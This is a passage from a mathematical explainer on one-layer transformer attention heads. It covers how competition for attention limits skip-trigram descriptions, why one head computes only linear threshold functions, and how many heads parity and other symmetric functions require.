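A numerical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that, for some destination, a head gives scores of 4.50 to token A, 2.20 to token B and 0 to a filler token. The exponentials of these scores are about 90, 9 and 1. Suppose also that B has an OV entry of 10 for some output Z, while A and the filler have entries of 0.

| Tokens present | Share of attention on B | Contribution to Z |
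|---|---|---|
| filler | none | 0 |
| B and filler | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9.0 |
| A and filler | none | 0 |
| A, B and filler | 9/100 = 0.09 | 0.9 |

B adds 9 to the logit when A is absent and 0.9 when A is present, even though B's entries in the two tables do not change. The check for interactions gives 0.9 − 9 − 0 + 0 = −8.1.

Competition for attention can reverse the effect that an entry appears to have. Suppose that A has an OV entry of 1 for Z. Read alone, this entry suggests that A raises Z's logit. But adding A to a sequence with B and the filler changes the head's contribution from 9 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.8. A lowers the logit by 7.2 because it takes attention away from B, which raises the logit more.

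Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the attention pattern is technically a function of all the possible source tokens. They added that, for a given amount of attention, the effect on the output depends only on the source token. That is correct, but it does not specify how much attention the source token will get.

### A function that no set of skip-trigrams can compute

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that this omission makes the claim false if read as a mathematical equivalence. He gave an example with only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and must predict the fourth. This requires computing an XOR, because the fourth letter is T if either the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, and F otherwise.

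A set of skip-trigrams can't solve the task. Q is always the current token, so the rules can only add one amount for the first letter and another for the second, plus a constant from the direct path. Let m be the logit of T minus the logit of F. A correct model needs m to be positive for AC and BD and negative for AD and BC. In an additive model, however,

m(AC) + m(BD) = m(AD) + m(BC)

because each side contains the amounts for A, B, C and D once, and the constant twice. The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative.

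One layer with two heads solves it easily. Shlegeris used scores of plus and minus 100,000, which make the attention all or nothing, but 5 is large enough:

| Token read | Head 1: score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: score | Head 2: raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | nothing | 5 | nothing |
| B | 5 | nothing | −5 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −5 | nothing | −5 | nothing |

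If the first letter is A, head 1 puts 98.7% of its attention on the second letter and gives the right answer. Head 2 attends almost entirely to A and puts only 0.7% of its attention on the second letter. If the first letter is B, the heads swap roles. A and B write nothing and only determine which head reads C or D.

Shlegeris thought that ordinary training would probably find this solution easily. He also argued that longer rules wouldn't make the description complete. A four-token rule could handle this example, but for any fixed rule length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute functions that a sum of rules of that length can't. Even a single head can compute functions that skip-trigrams can't describe, and he used two heads only because XOR is a clean example.

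His second objection was to the claim that all the parameters were now understandable. He imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. Such a head could turn off in computer code by giving very high attention scores to Python keywords and writing nothing when it attends to them. The rows for those keywords in the OV table would be close to zero, so a search for large effects would miss the keywords, even though they determine whether any of the head's other rules apply.

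### Competition in trained models

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* cites Shlegeris to support its results. The paper's one-layer model with two heads always found the name that appeared only once, whereas a model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. The paper argues that a skip-gram model can't do this task.

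That holds for rules that ignore position, but not for rules that use it. Every sequence gives two names and then repeats one of them, so a model can add 1 to the logit of each name in the first two name positions and subtract 1 for the name in the third. The unrepeated name ends up with 1 and every other name with 0. Two heads with fixed attention could do this, one copying and one subtracting, with no competition between sources. In the trained model, the second head instead read different positions depending on which name was repeated. This is an example of attention that depends on context, but the task doesn't prove that such attention was necessary.

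*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* shows competition more clearly. The input contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, in any order and possibly equal, and ends in 0. Each unordered pair has its own correct output. In a trained model with two heads, each head had a strict ranking of the signal tokens and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was 1, 4, 3, 2.

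When the input contains 2 and 3, the first head reads 2. It scores 2 highest, so it would read 2 whatever the other token was, and it raises the outputs for all pairs that contain a 2. The second head reads 3, which it does only when 1 and 4 are absent, so it raises only the outputs for (2, 3) and (3, 3). The output for (2, 3) is the only one that both heads raise. What the second head writes when it reads 3 can't be explained without its scores for 1 and 4, neither of which is in the input. The task doesn't require this scheme, since a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve it.

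### The reply from the framework's side

A researcher who helped write the 2021 framework replied to Shlegeris in a comment. He welcomed the example and said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He didn't think the example made skip-trigrams the wrong unit of description, and he compared QK entries to the binding affinities of proteins. A protein with a high affinity can block another from binding, but biologists still find it useful to say that each protein has its own affinity. He also thought Shlegeris had read a stronger claim into the paper than the team intended. The word "independent" referred to separate heads, whose contributions add up, and not to rules within a head.

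Another commenter agreed that one-layer models do more than apply skip-trigrams and listed several things that they might be doing. These were guesses about likely behaviour, not findings:

- Rules can fade with distance. "Keep … in mind" is a sensible prediction only if "keep" was recent, and a position term in the attention score can lower the scores of distant sources. The token that marks the start of the text can then absorb the attention when no rule applies, so that the head doesn't have to read something nearby.
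- Rules can form a hierarchy, in which one rule prevents another from acting. The preference orders in the toy model above are an instance.
- A head can choose how to treat repeated sources. If the start token has a score of 0 and A has a score of 10, the first A takes over 99.99% of the attention and further copies change almost nothing. If the start token has a score of 5 and A has a score of 0, one copy gets about 0.7% and three copies get about 2.0%, so the effect is close to a count.
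- Heads can detect the type of text. Words such as "yield" and "return" are much more common in code, and a head could read them from any later position and raise the tokens that are frequent there.
- A head can read the previous token whatever the current one is. The tokenizer may split "can't" and "don't" so that both end in the same token, and the one before it then shows which word it was.

As the case of repeated sources also shows, the 2021 description is nearly right when the start token takes nearly all of the attention. The softmax denominator then hardly changes as other tokens are added or removed, so each of the other sources gets a small, nearly constant weight, and their contributions are nearly additive, as in a true sum of skip-trigrams. The description is least accurate when a few high-scoring sources share most of the attention.

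### What survives of the 2021 claim

Apart from the effects of position and layer normalisation, the tables fully describe what the heads do. For a given destination, two QK entries determine the ratio between the attention weights of two sources. In the numerical case, A gets ten times the weight of B in every sequence that contains one of each. An OV entry limits how far the head can move a logit by attending to a source, since attention weights can't exceed 1. None of this requires running the model on any text.

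A source token's attention weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the sequence, so it can't be read directly from the tables. One can look up those scores too and do the division, but that amounts to running the model by hand. The tables are therefore readable, but one can't use them to predict the model's behaviour one rule at a time. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of a giant linear regression, in which each coefficient has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. The comparison fits the OV entries once the attention weights are known, but it doesn't fit the QK entries.

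It is less clear how much this matters for models trained on ordinary text. Shlegeris mentioned an informal investigation in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a language model moderately well, but he had seen no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation was useful for interpretability.

Understanding why heads attend where they do was also the main difficulty in later work on larger models. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call it the core remaining problem in *Progress on Attention*. They also found preliminary evidence that what a head moves and where it moves it are coupled. In one comparison, features trained to capture both were somewhat easier to interpret than features trained without regard to how information moves. Separate weight matrices determine what is moved and where, but training adjusts them together, so someone who studies one at a time may miss patterns that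 involve both.

### Whether the weights alone can show a bug

The discussion of Shlegeris's argument also considered the word "bug". The weights contain both keep … in → mind and keep … in → bay, and nothing in them marks the second as wrong. The framework author acknowledged that the team had used its own knowledge of English to tell them apart. An impartial description of the mechanism would list both rules, and calling one an error requires an outside standard, such as the training data.

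Shlegeris wanted to go further, and was sceptical of trying to understand any model without looking at its inputs, because its internal workings depend so closely on facts about the data. Competition for attention gives this view some support. If A and B never occur in the same text, B always gets 0.9 of the attention in the numerical case, and A's high score doesn't affect what B does. The tables don't show which tokens occur together.

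The framework author agreed that data help, as a record of a program's execution helps someone reconstruct its source code. But he worried about safety, which depends on what a model does with unfamiliar inputs. A table of binding affinities predicts what happens in an unusual mixture of proteins, whereas a list of which proteins block which in practice is shorter but may fail there. One can derive the list from the table and knowledge of which proteins occur together, but cannot derive the table from the list. He recalled studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He saw clear patterns at once, but they did not hold across the full range of text, where the same components often did mainly other things.

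The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The weights determine what the head would do with any input, including one that never occurs in training. Whether an entry ever matters, and whether its effect is a mistake, depends on the inputs the head actually receives.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems with one attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had described the head as part of the model's method for tracking line length. On a broad range of text, the head also linked the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Individual examples seemed consistent with a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

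## What a single head can compute from several tokens

Because tokens compete for attention, a head's output is hard to predict by considering one rule at a time, but it has a simple algebraic form. When the inputs are bits and the query is fixed, that form determines exactly which yes-or-no functions one head can compute.

### One sum divided by another

Suppose that a sequence consists of n bits followed by "?", with the yes-or-no readout from the first section. Two numbers then describe everything a source token does in a given head. Its raw weight r is the exponential of its attention score. Its value u is the amount the head would add to the readout's weighted sum if it attended to that token alone. With both sums running over the n bits, the head contributes

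(r_? u_? + Σ r_i u_i) / (r_? + Σ r_i)

Because the query never changes, r_i and u_i depend only on the position i and the bit found there. Any function of a single bit is a constant plus a multiple of that bit. For example, a raw weight of 1 for "0" and 9 for "1" is 1 + 8x. The product r_i u_i also depends on one bit only, so it has the same form, and adding everything up gives

contribution = (b + A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ) / (d + C₁x₁ + … + Cₙxₙ)

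The head contributes one affine function of the bits divided by another, where an affine function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The denominator is always positive because it is a sum of exponentials. Viswanathan and colleagues call this ratio a linear-fractional atom and prove that the score of a model with several heads is a constant plus one atom per head. The constant comes from the direct path and the readout threshold.

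They also show that a head can produce only some ratios. If the model adds positional embeddings to token embeddings, switching a bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector at every position. This changes the score by the same amount at each position, which multiplies the raw weight by the same factor. C₁ to Cₙ must therefore be all positive, all negative or all zero. If they are all zero, A₁ to Aₙ must also share a sign or all be zero.

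This seems to rule out a function as simple as x₁ − x₂, which has a constant denominator and slopes of opposite sign. But (2x₁ − 2x₂) / (1 + x₁ + x₂) has the same value on all four inputs, and it meets the conditions. To build it, let "1" have a raw weight of 4, and "0" and "?" a raw weight of 1. Let the value be 2 at the first position, −2 at the second and 0 at "?", whatever the bits are:

| Input | Weighted values | Total raw weight | Output |
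|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 ? | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 0 ? | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 1 ? | 2 − 8 = −6 | 6 | −1 |
| 1 1 ? | 8 − 8 = 0 | 9 | 0 |

The head's output is perfectly additive even though its attention weights shift with every input.

### Which yes-or-no functions this allows

If N is the numerator, D the denominator and c the constant, the model outputs yes when c + N/D is positive. Since D is positive, c + N/D has the same sign as cD + N. Both N and D are affine, so cD + N is too. A model with one head can therefore compute only linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a constant.

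A single head can compute whether any condition of the form θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ > 0 holds. Viswanathan and colleagues divide the left side by 1 + x₁ + … + xₙ, which keeps its sign and gives a ratio that a head can produce. Their general construction gives every "1" a raw weight of n + 2, and every "0" and the "?" a raw weight of 1. Position i has the value θ_i, and "?" has the value (n + 1)θ₀ minus the sum of θ₁ through θₙ.

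For example, "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" can be written as 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5. The recipe gives each "1" a raw weight of 5 and every other token a raw weight of 1, and the values at the four positions are 2, 1, 1 and −10. For "1 0 0 ?" the head outputs (10 + 1 + 1 − 10)/8 = 0.25, so the answer is yes. For "0 1 0 ?" it outputs (2 + 5 + 1 − 10)/8 = −0.25, so the answer is no.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol derived this theorem, and the team then checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step mechanically. The theorem covers what suitable weights can represent, with no limit on the size of the vectors. It does not cover which weights training finds.

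Linear threshold functions include majority votes, "at least k of the n bits are 1", and the comparison of two binary numbers. They exclude "exactly one bit is 1", "the two bits are equal", and "if s is 1, report x, otherwise report y". With the inputs in the order s, x, y, this last function outputs 1 for 110 and 001, and 0 for 101 and 010. Each pair has exactly one 1 in each position, so any weighted sum has the same total over both pairs. But a linear threshold function would need the first total to be above twice the threshold and the second to be at or below it.

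The same multiplication works when a model chooses the largest of several logits. All the logits share the denominator D, so multiplying them by D keeps their order and makes each one a sum with one term per source token. A single head can still produce logits that no sum of skip-trigrams matches, as in the previous section's examples of competition. But if the rules may also depend on position, some set of skip-trigrams gives the same top answer as the head on every input. Competition within one head therefore changes how strongly the model prefers an answer, but a model needs a second head for competition to produce top answers that additive rules cannot match.

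### AND, OR, and the extremes of a list

For two bits, let "1" have the value 1 and "0" the value 0, and let the score of "?" be so low that the head ignores it. The output then depends on how many ones there are and on the ratio between the raw weights of "1" and "0":

| Raw weight of "1" relative to "0" | No ones | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

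With a threshold of 0.5, the first row computes OR and the last computes AND. Unequal weights aren't necessary, because the output rises with the number of ones in every row. In the middle row, which weights the tokens equally, a threshold of 0.25 gives OR and a threshold of 0.75 gives AND.

The weights do change what the head contributes. The check for interactions from the first section gives −0.8 in the first row, 0 in the second and 0.8 in the third. If the head attends mostly to ones, a second "1" barely changes its output, whereas if it attends mostly to zeros, its output stays low until no "0" remains. A more extreme ratio brings the outputs as close as desired to 0, 1, 1 or to 0, 0, 1, so one head can put a good approximation of either function directly into a logit, before any threshold.

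AND is the minimum of two bits and OR is the maximum, and the method extends to longer lists of larger numbers. A head can find the maximum if its attention scores rise steeply with the number at each position. If the score rises by about 2.3 for each increase of 1 in the number, the raw weight is multiplied by 10 each time. In the list "3 7 5", the 7 then gets 99% of the attention. If each number's value is the number itself, the head outputs about 6.98. A linear readout can round this by giving each candidate y the logit 2y · 6.98 − y², which is largest for the whole number nearest to 6.98. Changing the 5 to a 6 hardly affects the result, because the 7 still gets most of the attention. The method relies on this competition for attention between tokens, which is a drawback in a table of skip-trigrams.

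Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, give a construction for computing the minimum that needs only small whole numbers in the values. Each number from 1 to M gets a code, a list of about 8 ln M entries, each 1 or −1, and any two codes differ in at least a quarter of their entries. The attention score falls steeply as the number grows, so the head's output is almost exactly the code of the smallest number in the input. The readout then compares this output with every code.

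For a list of ten numbers between 1 and 100, the formulas give codes of 37 entries and an attention score that drops by 9 from each number to the next larger one. The smallest number in the list then gets more than 99.8% of the attention. The output's dot product with that number's code is at least 36.8, and with every other code it is below 18.6. Reversing the sign of the scores makes the head find the maximum instead. The trained model mentioned earlier uses the same principle, since its single head attends more to larger tokens. Finding both the minimum and the maximum with one head takes far more resources, for reasons covered under the question of how many heads a function needs.

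### Why one head cannot compute XOR

XOR isn't a linear threshold function, so the theorem already rules it out, but a direct proof shows what goes wrong. Consider first a head without positional information, the setting in which Hsu and Xu recount the argument. The inputs "0 1 ?" and "1 0 ?" contain the same tokens, so the head writes the same vector for both. Let N now stand for the vector version of the numerator, the sum of what the tokens write, each multiplied by its raw weight. A mixed input has one "0" and one "1", which is halfway between two zeros and two ones. So N(01) is the average of N(00) and N(11), and D(01) is the average of D(00) and D(11). Dividing one by the other gives

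output(01) = [D(00) · output(00) + D(11) · output(11)] / [D(00) + D(11)]

This is a weighted average, so the output for a mixed input lies on the straight line segment between the outputs for "00" and "11". Unequal attention only changes where on the segment the output lies. In the OR head above, the totals are 2 for "00" and 18 for "11", and the outputs are 0 and 1, so the output for a mixed input is (2 · 0 + 18 · 1)/20 = 0.9.

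A linear readout rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along a segment. It can't be above the threshold in the middle and at or below it at both ends, or the reverse, so no linear readout separates the mixed inputs from the other two.

With positional embeddings, "0 1 ?" and "1 0 ?" can have different outputs, and neither has to lie on that segment. But each position still adds its own terms to N and D. Between them, "00" and "11" contain each bit once at each position, and so do "01" and "10". It follows that

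N(00) + N(11) = N(01) + N(10)

D(00) + D(11) = D(01) + D(10)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives a point that lies on both the segment from output(00) to output(11) and the segment from output(01) to output(10). No threshold can put the first pair of outputs on one side and the second pair on the other, because this point would have to be on both sides. For example, the head for x₁ − x₂ outputs −1 and 1 for the mixed inputs and 0 for the others, so its two segments meet at 0.

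The argument resembles the one that ruled out skip-trigrams for Shlegeris's four strings, where the logits were additive. Here, dividing by D makes the logits non-additive, but the answer depends on D times the difference between the readout and its threshold, which is still additive. One head can get at most three of the four inputs right, for instance by computing OR.

Wider vectors don't help. All the vectors in the model influence the answer through the raw weights and values, and Rajaraman and colleagues count at most 4n + 2 of these for one head and n bits, whatever the number of dimensions. For two bits, that is ten numbers, plus the threshold. The proof requires only that the raw weights be positive, so extra dimensions could only provide more ways to arrive at the same ten numbers. More precise arithmetic doesn't help either, because the equations hold exactly for real numbers.

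The choice of positional embedding doesn't matter. Rajaraman and colleagues give each combination of token and position its own unrelated vector, which includes adding a positional embedding to a token embedding as a special case. Rotary embeddings also make no difference, because a source's score at a fixed readout position still depends only on its own token and position.

Hsu and Xu leave the effect of layer normalisation as an open direction, but a short calculation shows that it can matter. Let a head attend equally to all three tokens, where "0" writes (1, 0), "1" writes (0, 1), and "?" writes nothing and has a zero embedding. The output points along (1, 0) for "00", along (0, 1) for "11" and along (1, 1) for the mixed inputs. If the model rescales each vector to length 1 before the readout, the sum of the entries is 1 for "00" and "11" but about 1.41 for "01" and "10". A threshold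 of 1.2 then computes XOR with one head. Before rescaling, the mixed output is the midpoint between the outputs for "00" and "11", so no straight line can separate it from both. Rescaling moves all three onto a circle, where a straight line can. This doesn't help a model that compares two logits without any added constants, because rescaling leaves their order unchanged.

Two heads are enough to compute the XOR of two bits. The question of how many heads XOR needs arose from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, described by Viswanathan and colleagues. A linear readout could recover parity only weakly from any one head but almost perfectly from all the heads together. The theorem offers a structural reason for the weak single-head result, though it doesn't show how the trained heads divided the computation.

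### Selecting one end of an arrow

*Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) studies the Endpoint Selection Problem, a task that looks easier than XOR. A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by arrows. The input names the two ends of one arrow, then a selector, 1 or 2, and then a query token # that never changes. The model must repeat the first vertex if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2, so "a b 1 #" should give a and "a b 2 #" should give b.

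One head can solve this task as long as the arrows never form a cycle. For example, suppose the arrows are a → b, b → c and a → c, and the head attends equally to all four tokens. Each vertex token raises its own logit by 10. Selector 1 raises the logits of a, b and c by 3, 2 and 1, and selector 2 raises them by 1, 2 and 3. Before the division by four, "a c 1 #" gives 13 for a and 11 for c, while "a c 2 #" gives 11 for a and 13 for c, so the head answers both correctly. It doesn't use the order of the two vertices in the input. It works because every arrow runs from an earlier letter to a later one, so the first vertex is always the one earlier in the alphabet.

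Adding the arrow c → a breaks this shortcut. The correct answer to "c a 1 #" is c, but the head still favours a. Positional embeddings could favour c because it comes first, but the head would then need to overcome that positional bias when the selector is 2.

No weights work for any graph with a cycle. Tesfaye and colleagues prove this by shortening the cycle one vertex at a time, but it also follows from adding up all the conditions at once. For each arrow u → v, the logit of u minus the logit of v, multiplied by the positive denominator, is the sum of two terms. One comes from the vertices and # and doesn't depend on the selector. The other is the selector's support for u minus its support for v. Each vertex in a cycle starts one arrow and ends one, so the selector's terms cancel when added around the cycle, leaving only the sum of the vertex terms. That sum must be positive for the model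 to be right for selector 1 and negative for it to be right for selector 2.

On the smallest cycle, with edges a → b and b → a, the task is equivalent to XOR. One bit is the order of the two vertices, the other is the selector, and the answer is a if the bits are equal. The proof again assumes no limit on dimension or precision.

If the graph has m arrows and the largest set of arrows without a cycle has m′, the lowest error a one-head model can reach is (m − m′)/2m. For a graph with arrows in both directions between every pair of vertices, the largest such set contains half of the arrows, so the lowest error is 25%. Finding the largest set is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most researchers doubt one exists. Finding the best one-head weights for an arbitrary graph is therefore hard as well.

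Two heads solve the task for every graph. In the construction of Tesfaye and colleagues, head 1 gives the vertex in position 1 a score of 1, head 2 does the same for position 2, and most other scores are 0. The exception is that selector 1 has a very low score in head 1, and selector 2 has one in head 2, which leaves more attention for the vertex that the head favours. If the selector is 2, the attention is divided like this:

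| Head | First vertex | Second vertex |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| Head 2 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Total | 0.687 | 0.751 |

The second vertex wins by a small margin, and by symmetry the first one wins if the selector is 1. The vertices can be evenly spaced points on a circle, so two coordinates identify any number of them. The positions and the query take three more, so the model needs only five dimensions. It needs more precision as the graph grows, because neighbouring points get closer together, but the number of digits grows only logarithmically with the number of vertices.

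The team also trained models on the task, this time with residual connections and layer normalisation. One-head models learned graphs without cycles almost perfectly, and two-head models learned graphs of every kind. On graphs with arrows in both directions, one-head models reached accuracies of about 65% to 72%, below the 75% that the theory allows. Adding dimensions didn't close that gap, so training failed to find the best one-head weights even where they are known to exist. The trained two-head models also needed more dimensions than the construction, and the number they needed appeared to grow slowly with the size of the graph.

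### What changes when the query can vary

The Endpoint Selection Problem is hard for one head only because the model gives its answer at #. Hsu and Xu point out that the impossibility disappears if the model answers at the selector instead, and they attribute the difficulty to how the task requires the head to be used. At the selector, the query can depend on whether the selector is 1 or 2. Suppose the query gives a score of 3 to the vertex in the named position and 0 to the other vertex and the selector. The head then puts 91% of its attention on the correct vertex and copies it, without using any information about which arrows the graph contains.

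Tesfaye and colleagues draw the same distinction. In a related task, Index Lookup, the last token specifies a position, and the model has to return the token there. Earlier work solved this task with one head and a small feed-forward layer, using the index token as the query. Tesfaye and colleagues chose a fixed query to prevent this direct match between a selector and a position.

The restriction isn't entirely artificial, because the current token often lacks the information that matters. Tesfaye and colleagues rewrite "a b 1 #" as "1 a 2 b # 1 #". A model can continue this sequence by doing an induction head's lookup twice. The token after the earlier # is 1, and the token after the earlier 1 is a. The final # is the same whichever vertex is correct, so their proof still applies, and one head in one layer can't do the task.

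The fixed query matters just as much for XOR. The following construction is a simple derivation from the attention formula. Drop the "?" and read the answer at the second bit, where the head can attend to the first bit or to the second bit itself. Let the score of the first bit be 3 if the two bits differ and −3 if they are equal, and let the second bit always give itself a score of 0. Let the first position have the value 1 and the second the value 0, whatever the bits are. The head's output is then just its attention weight on the first position:

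| Input | Score of first bit | Score of second bit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives XOR. The values carry no information about the bits, so the whole answer comes from where the head reads.

Ordinary embeddings can supply these scores. If the bits are represented as −1 and 1, the score can be −3 times the product of the destination and source bits, which is 3 when they differ and −3 when they are equal. The second bit would then score −3 with itself, so a positional term adds 3 to bring that score to 0. Two-dimensional queries and keys are enough.

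The earlier proof fails at its first step, which assumed that each term in the numerator and denominator depends on one bit. The raw weight of the first bit now depends on both bits. This weight's values for "00" and "11" add up to about 0.1, and those for "01" and "10" add up to about 40.

The limits for a fixed query apply directly when the token at the readout position is always the same, such as the equals sign after a sum or the classification token that BERT adds to its input. A language model normally predicts from whatever token comes last, so its query varies, but the same limits apply once that token is held constant. For each choice of that token, the yes-or-no function of the remaining bits must be a linear threshold function. A single head that reads three bits and answers at the third therefore can't compute their parity, because fixing the third bit at 0 leaves the XOR of the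 first two, which isn't a linear threshold function.

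## How many heads a function needs

One head can't compute XOR at a fixed query, but two heads can. The OR-like head from the previous section outputs 0, 0.9 or 1 when the input contains zero, one or two 1s, and the AND-like head outputs 0, 0.1 or 1. A readout that subtracts the second output from the first gets 0, 0.8 or 0, so a threshold of 0.4 gives XOR.

To see why the second head helps, write c for the number of ones. The OR-like head outputs 9c/(2 + 8c) and the AND-like head c/(18 − 8c). Over a common denominator, the difference is

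80c(2 − c) / ((2 + 8c)(18 − 8c))

Multiplying one head's score by its denominator leaves a constant plus a multiple of c, which can change sign only once as c grows. With two heads, clearing both denominators multiplies each numerator by the other head's denominator. This produces a term in c², and a quadratic can be zero at both ends and positive in the middle.

The head complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of heads in one layer that can represent it. It is 0 for a function that always gives the same answer, 1 for any other linear threshold function, and 2 for XOR. In 2026, several groups worked out how it grows beyond that.

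### One head per bit for parity

In September 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, no matter how wide the vectors are or how precise the arithmetic is. Each additional head therefore lets a transformer compute at least one new function.

The case of two heads and three bits contains the whole argument for the lower limit. With t for the constant from the direct path and the threshold, the model answers 1 when t + N₁/D₁ + N₂/D₂ is positive. As with one head, multiplying by the positive denominators keeps the sign, so the model answers 1 when

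F = t D₁D₂ + N₁D₂ + N₂D₁

is positive. Each N and D is a sum in which every term depends on at most one bit. If we multiply out F, every term in the result is a product of two such pieces, so it depends on at most two of the three bits.

Suppose we add up F over the four inputs with an odd number of ones and subtract its values on the four inputs with an even number. A term that doesn't involve the third bit has the same value for 000 and 001, and one of these is even and the other odd, so the two values cancel. The remaining inputs pair up in the same way. Every term leaves out some bit, so every term cancels and the total is 0. But if the model computed parity, F would be positive on all the odd inputs and zero or negative on all the even ones, so the total would be positive. The same argument works for k heads and k + 1 bits, because each term is a product of k pieces and leaves out at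 least one bit.

For one head and two bits, this is the argument from the previous section.

### Building parity from simple fractions

To show that k heads are enough, Rajaraman and colleagues start from a fraction with the right signs and split it into one piece per head. For two bits, the fraction is

(c − 0.5)(c − 1.5) / ((c + 1)(c + 2))

The denominator is positive, and the numerator changes sign between 0 and 1 and again between 1 and 2. The fraction is therefore positive when c is even and negative when it is odd, so the readout answers 1 when it is negative. The method of partial fractions, familiar from calculus, rewrites it as a sum:

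1 + 3.75/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2)

Head 1 supplies the second term. It gives each "0" a raw weight of 0.5 and each "1" a raw weight of 1.5, and the score of "?" is so low that its weight is negligible. The raw weights of the two bits add up to c + 1. Each bit has to contribute 1.875 to the numerator, so the value of "0" is 1.875/0.5 = 3.75 and that of "1" is 1.875/1.5 = 1.25. Head 2 works the same way, with raw weights of 1 and 2 and values of −4.375 and about −2.19.

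| Number of ones | Constant | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.75 | −4.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.188 | 0.0625 |

The signs are right, but the margins are small compared with what the heads write. When the input has one "1", two contributions of about 2 and 3 have to cancel to within 0.042. The margins get much smaller with more bits. In the same recipe for four bits, when the input has three ones, the heads write about 2.46, −21.66, 46.92 and −28.73, which add up to −0.0011 once the constant 1 is included. An error of one part in 10,000 in the third head's output would give the wrong answer.

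Multiplying all the values by 1,000 would enlarge both the margin and the errors. For two bits, the OR-like and AND-like heads avoid the problem, since their outputs are at most 1 and the result is 0.4 away from the threshold on every input. That method doesn't extend directly to longer inputs. If a head ignores position, its output as a function of c is a hyperbola, which can rise steeply near c = 0 or c = n but not in between. So a head can switch sharply at the right place only for the first and last changes of parity.

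### Selecting an endpoint with several bits

The proof of the lower bound requires only that the query is fixed and that each source token depends on at most one bit, so it applies to any task that parity can be translated into token by token. Rajaraman and colleagues use it for an extended Endpoint Selection Problem, whose input contains k selector bits and two different vertices. The model must output the first vertex if the number of ones among the selector bits is even, and the second if it is odd.

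This takes exactly k + 1 heads. That many are needed because, when the vocabulary has only two vertices, their order is one more bit, so the task includes computing the parity of k + 1 bits. A construction shows that k + 1 heads are also enough for any number of vertices. Each head copies both vertices but gives them unequal attention. The selector bits write nothing to the vertices' logits and affect the result only by taking attention away.

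With one selector bit c, for example, the logit of the first vertex minus that of the second can be

0.5/(c + 1) − 0.9/(c + 2)

Head 1 favours the first vertex and head 2 the second. When the selector c is 0, head 1's effect minus head 2's is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the first vertex wins. Changing c to 1 raises head 1's denominator from 1 to 2 and head 2's from 2 to 3. This halves head 1's effect but reduces head 2's by only a third, so the difference becomes 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 and the second vertex wins.

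The same reduction shows that a single layer needs at least k + 1 heads to follow a chain of k + 1 induction lookups. The number of heads in known constructions grows exponentially with the number of lookups, so the true minimum could be much higher.

### Functions that depend only on the number of ones

The formula for F also gives a lower bound on the number of heads needed for functions other than parity. The formula is a polynomial in the bits, and its degree is at most the number of heads. A function's threshold degree is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the right answer on every input, so a model needs at least that many heads to compute the function. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this for models that add a position vector to each token embedding, and Rajaraman and colleagues obtain the same polynomial when every combination of token and position has its own vector.

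The bound is exact for symmetric functions, which depend only on how many bits are 1. To find the number of heads, list the answers for no ones, one, two and so on up to n, and count how often the answer changes:

| Function | Answers as the number of ones rises | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 bits are 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 of 5 bits is 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 |
| All 5 bits are equal | 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 2 |
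| The number of ones among 9 bits is divisible by 3 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 | 6 |
| Parity of 9 bits | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 9 |

A long input doesn't by itself make a function expensive. Two heads can check whether exactly one of a thousand bits is 1.

We can show that fewer heads can't work by taking a polynomial with the right sign on every input and averaging it over all orderings of the bits. The right answer doesn't depend on the order, so the average still has the right sign. The average depends only on the number of ones, and as a polynomial in that number its degree is no higher than before. It must cross zero wherever the answer changes from one count to the next, so its degree must be at least the number of changes. For the upper limit, we can repeat the parity construction with one zero of the numerator for each change in the answer.

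Hsu and Xu found the same count in August 2026 for a model that ignores position. Viswanathan and colleagues found it independently and showed that positional embeddings don't lower it. Positions let a model compute functions that aren't symmetric, but the averaging argument shows that they give no advantage for symmetric functions.

### A function that needs more heads than its degree

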